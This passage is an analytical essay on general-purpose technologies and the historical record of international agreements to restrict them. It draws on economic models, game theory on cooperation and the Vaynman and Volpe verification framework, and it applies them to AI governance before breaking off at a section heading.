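# General-purpose technologies and international control: the historical record and what it implies for AI

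## What a general-purpose technology is, and what controlling one would mean

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of an economy use as an input, that keeps improving for decades, and that makes research more rewarding in the sectors that use it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) proposed the term in *General Purpose Technologies* to explain how a handful of inventions could drive growth across whole economies. It has since entered debates on international politics, often as part of the claim that states have never agreed to restrict the use of such a technology. The claim bears on AI, which *AI and the Economy* (2026) counts as general-purpose. Whether it is true depends on which technologies count as general-purpose and what counts as a restriction, and people use both terms loosely.

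### Three marks, and the electric motor

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify general-purpose technologies by three characteristics, one of which is pervasiveness. A pervasive technology performs a generic function that many products and processes need. The steam engine and later the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, and electronics provided binary logic. People can seldom tell at the start how widely such a function will be used. Sewing and polishing by hand did not look like jobs for a rotating shaft, and few people in the early days of the integrated circuit would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing.

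Another mark of a general-purpose technology is scope for improvement. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent about twenty years later, and each drop brought in users who had found electronics too expensive. The last mark is innovational complementarity, which means that advances in the technology make its users' own research more productive, and users' advances make research on the technology more productive.

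Electric motors show all three. They made up less than 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Cheaper power explains part of the productivity gain that came with them, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attribute the larger part to factory owners rearranging their machines. A steam engine drove a central shaft, belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand nearest the engine. With a motor on each machine, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

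Factories took a long time to switch to electric power. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the electric share of factory power at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Owners had working plants built around shafts and belts and saw no profit in scrapping them, so many of them bought motors just to turn sections of the old shafting. When they built new plants in the 1920s, they could give each machine its own motor and use lighter, single-storey buildings that no longer had to support overhead shafts and belts. The redesigned factory was a separate invention from the motor, and the motor's users had to develop it themselves.

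### How progress on one side induces progress on the other

The formal model has one producer of the general-purpose input and many user sectors. Take chips as the input, and makers of hearing aids, computers and cars as the users. The producer chooses the quality of the chip, z, and sells it at a price w. Each user sector chooses its own level of technology, T, and pays research costs C(T) to get there. It picks the T that makes the following as large as possible:

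π(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here π is the sector's gross payoff, which rises when chips get better and falls when they get dearer. The central assumption concerns the cross-derivative of π in z and T:

∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

An improvement in a sector's own technology is worth more when the chips it uses are better. A carmaker, for example, gains little from advanced engine-control software if the chip that runs it is slow.

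The sector invests in T until the last increment earns only what it costs, which is where ∂π/∂T = C′(T). A better chip raises ∂π/∂T, so the sector chooses a higher T. The producer earns the margin between w and its unit cost c on every chip. Users with better technology buy more chips when quality improves, so a rise in any sector's T gives the producer a reason to raise z. A higher z or a lower w also adds users, because the chip becomes worth buying for sectors that had not bought it before.

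Suppose, for illustration, that a sector's gross payoff is z times T and its research cost is half of T squared. The sector then does best by choosing T = z. If z falls by half, the sector halves T as well, and its gross payoff falls to a quarter of its former level. If the sector had kept T unchanged, the payoff would have fallen only to half.

Producers and users of a general-purpose technology both create benefits they don't fully capture. The vertical externality runs between the producer and each user. A chip maker that improves its chips collects only part of what carmakers gain from them, and a carmaker that improves its cars adds to the demand for chips without sharing in the chip maker's profit. No single price solves this problem, because the producer needs a price above c to pay for its research, but any price above c weakens the users' incentive to do theirs. The horizontal externality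 runs among the users. When one sector buys more chips or improves its own products, the producer raises z, which benefits every other sector. Chip quality is therefore something like a public good for the users, and each of them underinvests in it. A large buyer willing to pay for quality beyond the current state of the art can start the process of improvement, as US military procurement did for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s.

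Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that when the producer and users of a general-purpose technology deal with each other only by buying and selling, both sides innovate "too little, too late". They prove the "too little" part by comparing the best outcome the market can reach with the social optimum, which has a better general-purpose technology (a higher z), more advanced technology in every sector that uses it (a higher T), and at least as many sectors taking part. The proof assumes that the producer's gain from a small improvement does not exceed the improvement's value to users as a whole, which they consider plausible but do not claim is always true. The "too late" part comes from a second version of the model, in which the two sides take turns innovating. For example, a computer maker can start designing for next year's processor now only if it knows roughly what that processor will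 do. The harder it is for each side to foresee the other's next step, the smaller each step is and the lower the level of technology at which the process settles.

### What a limit would cost

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote about markets, not treaties, but they trace what follows when the technology's quality, z, falls. Each sector's own technology level, T, falls with it, the producer's market shrinks, some sectors stop using the technology, and the producer has less reason to invest in quality. A treaty that capped z would force the first of these steps, reducing research in every user sector, including sectors the negotiators hadn't considered. A treaty that left z alone but closed off some large uses would do harm through the horizontal externality, because fewer buyers would be paying for improvements that all users share.

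Restricting a general-purpose technology therefore causes losses across the whole economy, and much of what is lost is inventions that nobody has made yet. An estimate made during the negotiations could cover existing uses but would miss later ones, which may account for most of the total. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect complementarity to be strongest early in a technology's era and to weaken later. This suggests that a limit prevents the most invention early on, when the losses are hardest to see.

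But the model omits harms, which is a large gap in the argument. Every spillover in the model is a benefit, so the social optimum always lies above the market outcome. If it included a term for accidents or weapons, the best level of z could well be lower than what the market supplies. The model gives a reason to expect restrictions to sacrifice large benefits, but it doesn't show whether the harm they prevent would justify that loss.

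### Which technologies belong to the class

The fullest list has four criteria and comes from Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar's 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. A general-purpose technology must be a single technology, recognisable as such throughout its life; it must start with much scope for improvement and come to be widely used across the economy; it must have many uses; and it must have many spillover effects, meaning it changes the value of other technologies or makes new ones possible.

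*Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history. The earliest are the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals and the smelting of ore. The wheel, writing, bronze, iron and the water wheel came next, followed by the three-masted sailing ship and printing. The steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity date from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology date from the twentieth. The last is nanotechnology, which Lipsey and his colleagues expected to qualify in the twenty-first.

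Other economic historians found the list too generous. David and Wright, looking at an earlier version, worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asked why the list includes ships but not the screw, when almost every mechanical device needs screws and a ship only moves things from one place to another. He also doubted whether "factory production" is a technique. Alexander Field pointed out that a felt-tipped pen also has many uses.

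Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer that general-purpose technologies lie at one end of a continuum, as monopoly does among market structures, and that borderline cases do not make the category useless. They also tighten the test by including the absence of close substitutes among their six later characteristics, which rules out the pen. They distinguish technologies with many uses, such as electricity, from those with a single generic use that most of the economy needs, such as railways and aeroplanes, but count both as general-purpose. Including both is more useful for studying international control, because states have tried hard to regulate some transport technologies.

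Another complaint is that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and Bekar and colleagues largely agree. The electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but they see no definite date when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells have had much of the potential but have never become efficient enough to spread. Observers did, however, identify biotechnology and nanotechnology early. Diplomats considering a young technology may therefore have to make decisions before anyone knows how widely it will be used.

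Attempts to determine from data which technologies are general-purpose have not helped much. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined US patent records and found that electrical patents had a narrower range of later citations than chemical ones. By that measure, electricity, the best-known example, would not qualify. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventor of a vacuum cleaner does not cite electricity, and *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) found that electrification had a clear effect on energy productivity in Swedish industries that put electricity to several uses. Petralia (2018) saw no consensus on how to identify general-purpose technologies from data. The reply about patents is convincing. Bekar and colleagues also argue more generally that a failure to find the characteristics never proves a technology lacks them. This defence is less satisfactory,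 because it makes the boundary of the category very hard to test independently.

The growth that general-purpose technologies are supposed to drive often does not appear in productivity statistics. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's engine. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, found that US productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electricity and information technology than at other times. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found that the gains from electric power differed widely by country and industry, with no general boost.

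One answer is that productivity gains take time. Steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy (IMF, 2025), and firms need years to reorganise around a new source of power. Bekar and colleagues instead remove productivity from the definition. They argue that lasers meet every criterion but never changed aggregate productivity noticeably, because they fitted into the existing economy. This preserves the concept but makes it less useful in arguments about control. If the gains can be small, late or confined to some countries, a government cannot tell from the label "general-purpose" alone how much it would give up by accepting a limit.

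### Five forms of international rule

"Control" covers arrangements that have little in common. The table sets out five, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | What states do | What stays free | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility rules | Agree on codes, frequencies or tariffs so that national systems work together | All uses | Shared radio frequencies |
| Denial controls | Refuse, alone or as a group, to export a technology to certain others | The group's own use | CoCom, the Western export committee of the Cold War |
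| Purpose ban | Forbid a technology for one end, such as weapons | All other uses | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Product phase-out | End a particular substance or product | The industry that used it | The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases |
| Restriction on the technology itself | Accept a limit, binding on the leading powers, on developing, possessing or generally using a technology | Only what the agreement allows | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 for atomic energy, never adopted |

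Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, similarly distinguishes rules on particular uses, rules on the development of the technology, and rules on the industrial inputs it needs. His precedents for the last are CoCom and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states harmonise their export controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Such controls can be strict and last for decades. But the states that impose them keep using the technology freely and usually want to stay ahead in it, so the controls are evidence that governments will restrict their rivals, but not that governments will restrict themselves.

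Actual agreements can combine forms of control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons and promises them help with civilian nuclear power, which amounts to a purpose ban. The members that already had the weapons agree not to pass them on, which is closer to a denial control.

Examples of full restriction on a technology are easiest to find among proposals. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describes the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy as far more radical than anything else diplomats then took seriously, including the United Nations charter. The plans would have given an international body powers to police countries within their own borders, and nobody made such proposals for any other weapon in that decade.

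### The claim to be tested

In these terms the historical claim reads as follows:

> No general-purpose technology has ever come under an agreed limit, binding on the leading powers, on developing, possessing or generally using it.

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts a use of biotechnology, so the common claim that no general-purpose technology has ever faced international restrictions on its use is false. The narrower claim, that no such technology has been restricted as a whole, also fits the reasoning people usually offer. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that AI, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, has countless uses outside the military, so a complete ban on military AI is unlikely, though states might still prohibit certain military uses. If that reasoning is right, we would expect the record to show some bans on particular purposes and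 no restrictions on a whole technology.

Some writers think the record is more favorable to control. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments ban or heavily regulate many technologies. It gives nuclear fission as the classic case and also cites US rules on drugs, housing and even hairdressing. Most of these are national rules, which are weak evidence about agreements between powers because a government can license medicines without its rivals doing the same. Fission is a stronger example. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an advocate of a treaty against superintelligence makes a more modest case, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol as things that have been done "to some extent".

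Anyone could easily make the claim true by definition, by excluding a technology that doesn't fit or by describing a treaty that doesn't fit as only a purpose ban. Nuclear energy, for example, is not among the 24 technologies listed by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, yet the economist Vernon Ruttan counted it as general-purpose. The best protection is to use Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list unchanged, since they drew it up to explain growth rather than to win an argument about treaties, and to examine nuclear energy as a disputed case.

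The word "never" also rests on fewer cases than the full list of 24 technologies suggests. Bronze, for example, spread long before anyone could have negotiated a multilateral treaty on it. Standing international organisations date only from the nineteenth century, and about a dozen of the 24 technologies, from the railway onwards, spread while such bodies existed. Two of those, mass production and lean production, are ways of organising work that no state has had much reason to prohibit. That leaves around ten real opportunities for control, some of them overlapping, and ten cases without an exception are weaker evidence than 24 would be.

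Governments did fear several of the ten technologies, including aircraft, ships and biotechnology. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the leading naval powers, but it did not restrict merchant shipping, so it was not a limit on the steamship as such. For aircraft and biotechnology, people proposed controls that went well beyond common standards, and states accepted some of them.

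## Coordination and collaboration: two kinds of agreement between states

Governments sometimes make joint rules about a technology because each needs its equipment to work with everyone else's, and sometimes because each wants the others to hold back and will hold back in return. The political scientist Arthur Stein drew this distinction in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982; reprinted with slight changes in *Why Nations Cooperate*, 1990). He called the first situation a dilemma of common aversions, which states solve by coordination, and the second a dilemma of common interests, which they solve by collaboration. Unlike coordination, collaboration needs monitoring and enforcement.

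### When states need to match

Suppose two states are choosing between technical standards A and B. State 1 has built its equipment around A, and State 2 has built its around B. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 2 picks A | State 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 picks A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 picks B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each state wants to pick A if the other picks A, and B if the other picks B, because both want to avoid a mismatch, which is their common aversion. Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. The states disagree about which equilibrium they prefer, and the more they disagree, the harder it is to settle on one. But once they have settled on A, switching to B would cut State 2's payoff from 3 to 1.

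Stein calls a coordination agreement self-enforcing because a state that breaks it immediately harms itself, even if nobody retaliates. The state also has no reason to break the agreement secretly. A state that abandons a shared standard does so openly, to push the others towards the standard it prefers. Conventions can therefore be enough, without an organisation to support them. Stein's examples include the common railway gauge in western Europe and the use of English between pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language.

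A convention can still favour one side. If Cadillacs always go first at a crossing, the same drivers always benefit, whereas a rule that the car on the right goes first spreads the advantage among drivers. Stein calls the Cadillac rule "coordination for the powerful", and Stephen Krasner later made power central to his account of international communications.

### When states need mutual restraint

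Now suppose that a technology does harm when both states use it freely, for example because each builds weapons with it.

| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 uses it freely |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 uses it freely** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 restrains itself, State 1 gets 4 from free use and 3 from restraint. If State 2 uses the technology freely, State 1 gets 1 from free use and 0 from restraint. State 1 therefore does better with free use whatever State 2 does, and the same is true of State 2. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, but both serve longer sentences than if they had stayed silent.

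An agreement on restraint has to hold states at an outcome that is not an equilibrium, because each can still gain by cheating, preferably in secret. If one cheats, the payoff to the state that kept its word falls from 3 to 0. Stein concludes that collaboration requires states to define cheating explicitly and be able to detect it immediately. He cites SALT, the US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms, and the International Coffee Agreement, whose members divided up the market and set up an elaborate system to monitor one another. Overfishing has the same incentive structure.

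### When no state wants the agreement

So far, a state that restrains itself loses only the chance to cheat. But a state that gives up a technology also loses its civilian uses. Let b be the civilian benefit it loses, in the same units as the payoffs.

| | State 2 restrains itself | State 2 uses it freely |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains itself** | 3 − b, 3 − b | −b, 4 |
| **State 1 uses it freely** | 4, −b | 1, 1 |

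The game remains a prisoner's dilemma while b is below 2. When b exceeds 2, mutual restraint gives both states a payoff below 1, which is less than they get from mutual free use. The dilemma then disappears, and neither government has a reason to ask for a treaty. Better inspection would not help, because neither wants the mutual restraint that inspectors would protect.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this situation Deadlock and advises scholars who observe conflict to consider it before asking why states failed to act on a common interest. States may also lack a treaty because they don't need one. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes cooperation from harmony, where each state's own best choice already suits the others and they have nothing to negotiate.

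Even when b is below 2, an agreement becomes more fragile as b rises. Suppose the states face the same choice in every round, and each responds to any cheating by returning permanently to free use. A state that cheats gains 1 + b once and then loses 2 − b in every later round. Restraint holds only if each state values the next round's payoff at least (1 + b)/3 as much as the present one.

| b | Mutual restraint pays each | Gain over mutual free use | One-time gain from cheating | Weight on the next round needed |
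|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | no agreement wanted |

A round here lasts as long as cheating can go unnoticed, so slow detection weakens an agreement in the same way impatience does. Stein did not expect repetition alone to keep states from cheating, because states can disappear and the stakes are often too high for a government to risk being cheated even once.

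The two states may lose different amounts from restraint. If State 1 loses nothing and State 2 loses 2.5, mutual restraint pays them 3 and 0.5. State 2 refuses because it would be 0.5 worse off than without an agreement, but State 1 would gain 2 and could compensate it. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) mentions a real exchange of this sort, in which states that join non-proliferation agreements receive technological assistance.

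For a general-purpose technology, b is likely to be large. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model implies that a limit on the technology reduces research in every sector that uses it. By extension, a state also loses when other states stop buying and improving the technology. The table omits this loss, so it understates the cost of mutual restraint. A narrower rule can lower b. If states ban one military purpose and civilian users can continue as before, the states again face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all benefit from an agreement but each is tempted to break it.

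### Bargaining before enforcement

Stein and Duncan Snidal both treat an issue as posing either a coordination problem or a collaboration problem. Snidal's 1985 article contrasted coordination with the prisoner's dilemma. He added that states have more reason to care about which standard they get if they expect to live with it for a long time, but he thought the stability of coordination would usually outweigh this concern.

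Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that most agreements involve both coordination and collaboration, rather than one or the other. Whether the subject is trade, arms or pollution, governments first have to bargain, because negotiators can write almost any treaty in many ways and their governments will disagree about which is best. Most agreements then need enforcement as well.

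In Fearon's model, two states prefer different versions of a deal. Both hold out until one concedes, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the chosen terms. When states care more about the future, the agreement is easier to enforce because future losses deter cheating. But both states also hold out longer, because they give more weight to the future benefits of better terms.

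In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10% a year and value the better deal 20% more than the worse one. In the equilibrium with the most delay, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. His formula gives an average wait of one year, or ten years if the discount rate is 1%. The result is less certain when states can offer compromises instead of waiting for the other to give in, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory has no clear answer for that case.

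States that expect every version of a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so someone who studies only actual negotiations will find many quarrels over terms and few over cheating. Governments that never negotiated a limit on some technology may not have wanted one, or they may have wanted one but seen no way to enforce it. Fearon suggests looking at whole issue areas instead of negotiations, and asking whether leaders believed they were giving up large benefits because agreements couldn't be enforced, and were trying to improve enforcement.

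### Whether states care about relative gains

Stein assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco disputed that assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He wrote from the realist tradition, which emphasises that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. In this view, a government must also consider whether a deal would help its rival more than itself.

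If states care only about the gap between them, they have no reason to agree in either of the original tables. Mutual restraint and mutual free use both leave a gap of zero, so restraint gains nothing. Matching on standard A leaves State 2 one point behind, while a mismatch leaves the states level, so State 2 insists on B, and State 1 likewise insists on A. Stein accepted that pure competitors have no common interests on which to base an agreement. A weaker concern about the gap is less of an obstacle. If State 2 subtracts half of State 1's lead from its own payoff, matching on A is still worth 2.5 to it, compared with 1 for a mismatch.

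Stein replies that in a world of more than two states, not every relationship can be zero-sum. Fearon argues more specifically that fear of relative gains blocks a deal only if a state expects its rival to use those gains for later threats or extortion, and the two cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. Snidal had already made the point about dividing the benefits in 1991. Grieco answered him in 1993 that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. But when Fearon looked at Grieco's own case, US negotiations with the European Community over non-tariff barriers, he found the two sides bargaining hard over shares, with little sign that either feared military threats or extortion.

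Fearon's argument is more convincing on trade, but Grieco's objection carries more weight for technologies with military uses, because a lead in one can later change which states are able to threaten others. Fearon grants that in such situations the state that fell behind may be too weak to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation may no longer protect an agreement.

### What follows for technology, and the trouble with payoffs

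Applied to technology, the theory predicts many compatibility rules that last with little inspection. It also predicts purpose bans and product phase-outs where states give up little by accepting them, perhaps because a substitute exists, with worries about cheating once they are in place. Denial controls should be hard to sustain, as cartels are, because each exporter would profit by selling while the others refuse. Limits on a whole general-purpose technology should be rare, and governments should mostly decline to negotiate them rather than sign them and cheat. Wide civilian use also makes monitoring harder where states do want a limit, while a risk of catastrophe could make them want one by reducing what they gain from unrestricted use.

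The main weakness is that nobody can observe the payoffs directly. Haggard and Simmons warn that the analyst is "tempted to construct the payoff in light of the outcomes". Such an analyst would infer that b was above 2 if states signed no treaty and below 2 if they signed one, an approach that fits every case after the fact but can't predict whether states will sign.

Scholars explain the failure of arms control in the 1950s in several ways. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, which suggests that the two sides faced a prisoner's dilemma and could not monitor compliance. Serious talks on missiles followed the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which fits this reading. Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most US officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get, which would be Deadlock. Fearon thinks that President Eisenhower and his secretary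 of state, John Foster Dulles, found the race costly but expected the Soviet economy to give out first, so they held out for better terms. In his 1990 book, Stein uses SALT as an example of a prisoner's dilemma, but elsewhere in the book he challenges the standard view that arms races have that structure.

Payoffs also change as people learn. Stein notes that for much of the nineteenth century, governments used quarantine rules to compete with one another. Discoveries about how cholera, yellow fever and plague spread then gave them a scientific basis for agreeing on common rules. New knowledge can likewise change a government's estimate of b, or of the harm from free use, even if the technology stays the same.

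The tables simplify in other ways. Governments can usually limit a technology by degrees, so their refusal to restrict all of it is weak evidence that they would refuse a narrower proposal. The civilian loss also falls on particular firms and consumers, some of which have far more influence over their government than others. Haggard and Simmons object that most game theory leaves out this domestic politics because it treats the state as a single actor.

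Historians can avoid the circularity by estimating the payoffs from evidence that predates the outcome, such as how much industry already depended on a technology, whether substitutes existed, and what officials wrote about inspection before any talks began. If officials rejected a limit they could easily have monitored, they probably did not want it. A long search for ways to monitor a limit suggests that they wanted one.

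## Why wide civilian use makes limits hard to verify

Wide civilian use gives a state more to lose by giving up a technology. It can also block an agreement that both sides want, because it makes inspection harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains how this happens and tests the explanation on the weapons technologies of the industrial age. The paper starts from a trade-off: inspectors who see enough of a rival's activity to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

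### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships were easy to distinguish because they had large guns and heavy armour, shipyards used special methods to build them, and disguising one as a merchant ship made it a worse warship. Military biotechnology is hard to distinguish because the same microbes and equipment can serve medical research or a weapons programme. When distinguishability is low, a state can break limits through activity that looks civilian, and its rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections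 to detect it.

Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. The higher it is, the more an inspection reveals beyond what inspectors came to check. Suppose states agree to limit armed drones and send inspectors to civilian drone factories to check that nobody is building armed ones. The inspectors might discover weak points that other military drones share, or work out how many drones the factory could produce in wartime. They might also learn trade secrets about the power systems of commercial models. Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, which helps explain why states have accepted nuclear inspections.

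Vaynman and Volpe based their concept of integration on the economics of general-purpose technologies. Its two components are pervasiveness, which they take from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, and marginal cost, which draws on Jovanovic and Rousseau's observation that such technologies become cheaper to use as they improve. They apply both components to the armed forces and to the economy, and grade each sphere separately. Innovational complementarity plays only a small part, as the "spillover potential" they consider under cost. A technology that is highly integrated in both spheres is therefore close to a general-purpose technology, but the categories differ, since helicopters and conventional explosives get high grades in both spheres and neither is on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies.

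### Four zones, 29 episodes

The two dimensions produce four zones. The last two columns show the number of historical episodes in each zone and the number in which states reached some agreement.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Few obstacles | 2 | 2 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Narrow agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 6 | 3 |
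| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Agreements with limited inspections or none | 16 | 16 |
| Dead zone | Low | High | Almost no agreements | 5 | 1 |

In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections to catch cheating but find them too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this zone, and Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, likewise warns that civilian AI models are cheap to repurpose for military use. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour, such as a ban on attacking satellites, instead of limits on what states may own. Other states can usually detect an attack, but only after it has caused damage.

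Their data set includes every technology that states have used since about 1760 as a weapon or a weapon platform (a vehicle or delivery system that carries weapons). They drew on existing lists and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, which gave 24 technologies. They graded each technology's distinguishability and integration as high or low. When a grade changed over time, they split the technology's history into two episodes, which gave 29 episodes in total. They then recorded whether states had reached or considered an agreement, how any agreement provided for monitoring, and whether detection or disclosure had worried the negotiators. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

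Ships and aircraft are in the disclosure-constraint zone, so a technology can be general-purpose without being in the dead zone. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspection provisions, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited combat aircraft and armoured vehicles among other weapons, allowed on-site inspections but restricted when and where they could take place. These treaties limited military ships and aircraft but not civilian ones.

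### How satellites entered the dead zone

Space technology began in the permissive zone. In the 1960s, early spy satellites often had to cross the poles to photograph their targets, so their orbits tended to reveal their purpose. Satellites were expensive and had few uses, mainly reconnaissance, early warning and communications for nuclear forces. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for any inspection. Some US military leaders had doubts, but the government decided that its own intelligence would reveal a violation large enough to matter. It also saw little reason for either side to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe found that officials had noted that ballistic missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively.

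Civilian and military spacecraft became harder to tell apart in the 1970s. Space stations and the planned US Space Shuttle could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the shuttle might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Meanwhile, armed forces came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and by the 1980s companies were using them in shipping and surveying.

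The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of diplomacy between 1978 and 1989. President Carter's space policy of May 1978 called for a verifiable ban, although senior officials had concluded the previous August that verification would be extremely difficult. In the talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the US space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't one. The Reagan administration rejected new proposals that the Soviet Union made in the early 1980s. It told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites, and that inspections might expose sensitive information about US space systems. Talks later in the decade also failed, even though both governments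 accepted detailed inspections of their missiles in 1987.

Long-range missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites under a proposed missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still used well-known open sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture of Soviet rockets to differences between the missiles and the space launchers, although the usual explanation is better reconnaissance satellites.

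This contrast is the best evidence for the theory. Worsening US–Soviet relations do not explain it well, since the anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments had signed SALT II that June. The Carter records, which predate the outcome, also show officials who wanted a ban but could not see how to verify it.

The Reagan records are less convincing because a report to Congress is a public defence of a policy, and the United States was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985. Governments that dislike an agreement can always ask for more certainty than inspectors can provide. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements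 about how much doubt to accept rather than seismological findings.

### The technologies left out

Vaynman and Volpe exclude any technology that cannot itself be a weapon or a weapon platform. This removes components such as semiconductors, enabling technologies such as electricity and internal combustion engines, support technologies such as railways and the telegraph, and means of production such as industrial manufacturing. Most of the standard general-purpose technologies are in these groups, so Vaynman and Volpe do not test their theory on them.

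In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe grade 12 of the excluded technologies. All 12 have high integration, and all except stealth and communications have low distinguishability, so ten would fall in the dead zone. The appendix reports no agreements to limit such technologies, "or even serious considerations" of any. Including them would have tripled the number of dead-zone episodes, and nearly all the added episodes would have been apparent successes for the theory. This is partly why Vaynman and Volpe left them out. They argue that states had little to gain from mutual restraint in these technologies and could both benefit from competing, so the lack of agreements might have nothing to do with inspection.

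The exclusion makes their test fairer, but it leaves two rival explanations for the record on general-purpose technologies. States may have wanted limits but been unable to verify them, or they may not have wanted limits, which Oye calls Deadlock.

There are archival records of proposals to limit anti-satellite weapons, searches for a way to inspect them, and failed talks. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the archives contain nothing similar for electricity or the telegraph. This suggests a lack of demand for limits on those two technologies, though Fearon warns that people may not propose limits that look unenforceable, and that could have happened here.

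Railways help to separate two possible reasons why states don't limit a technology: the difficulty of verification and the loss of civilian benefits. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a train line serves an army or a grain trade, but nobody can hide a railway. States could easily have checked a cap on total track length, yet apparently none seriously considered one. More generally, inspectors need to tell military from civilian use only when a treaty permits civilian use. Under a ban on the whole technology, any example they found would be a violation, though they would still have to find the hidden ones. The dead zone thus explains why states struggle to ban a military use while keeping the civilian ones. It does much less to explain why they don't ban both, for which the loss of civilian benefits is a simpler explanation.

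One detail in the appendix needs correcting. The appendix counts export control regimes as agreements when it discusses missiles and drones. By that standard, semiconductors and computers have also been under agreements, because the Wassenaar Arrangement covers them, though only with denial controls.

### How much the 29 episodes prove

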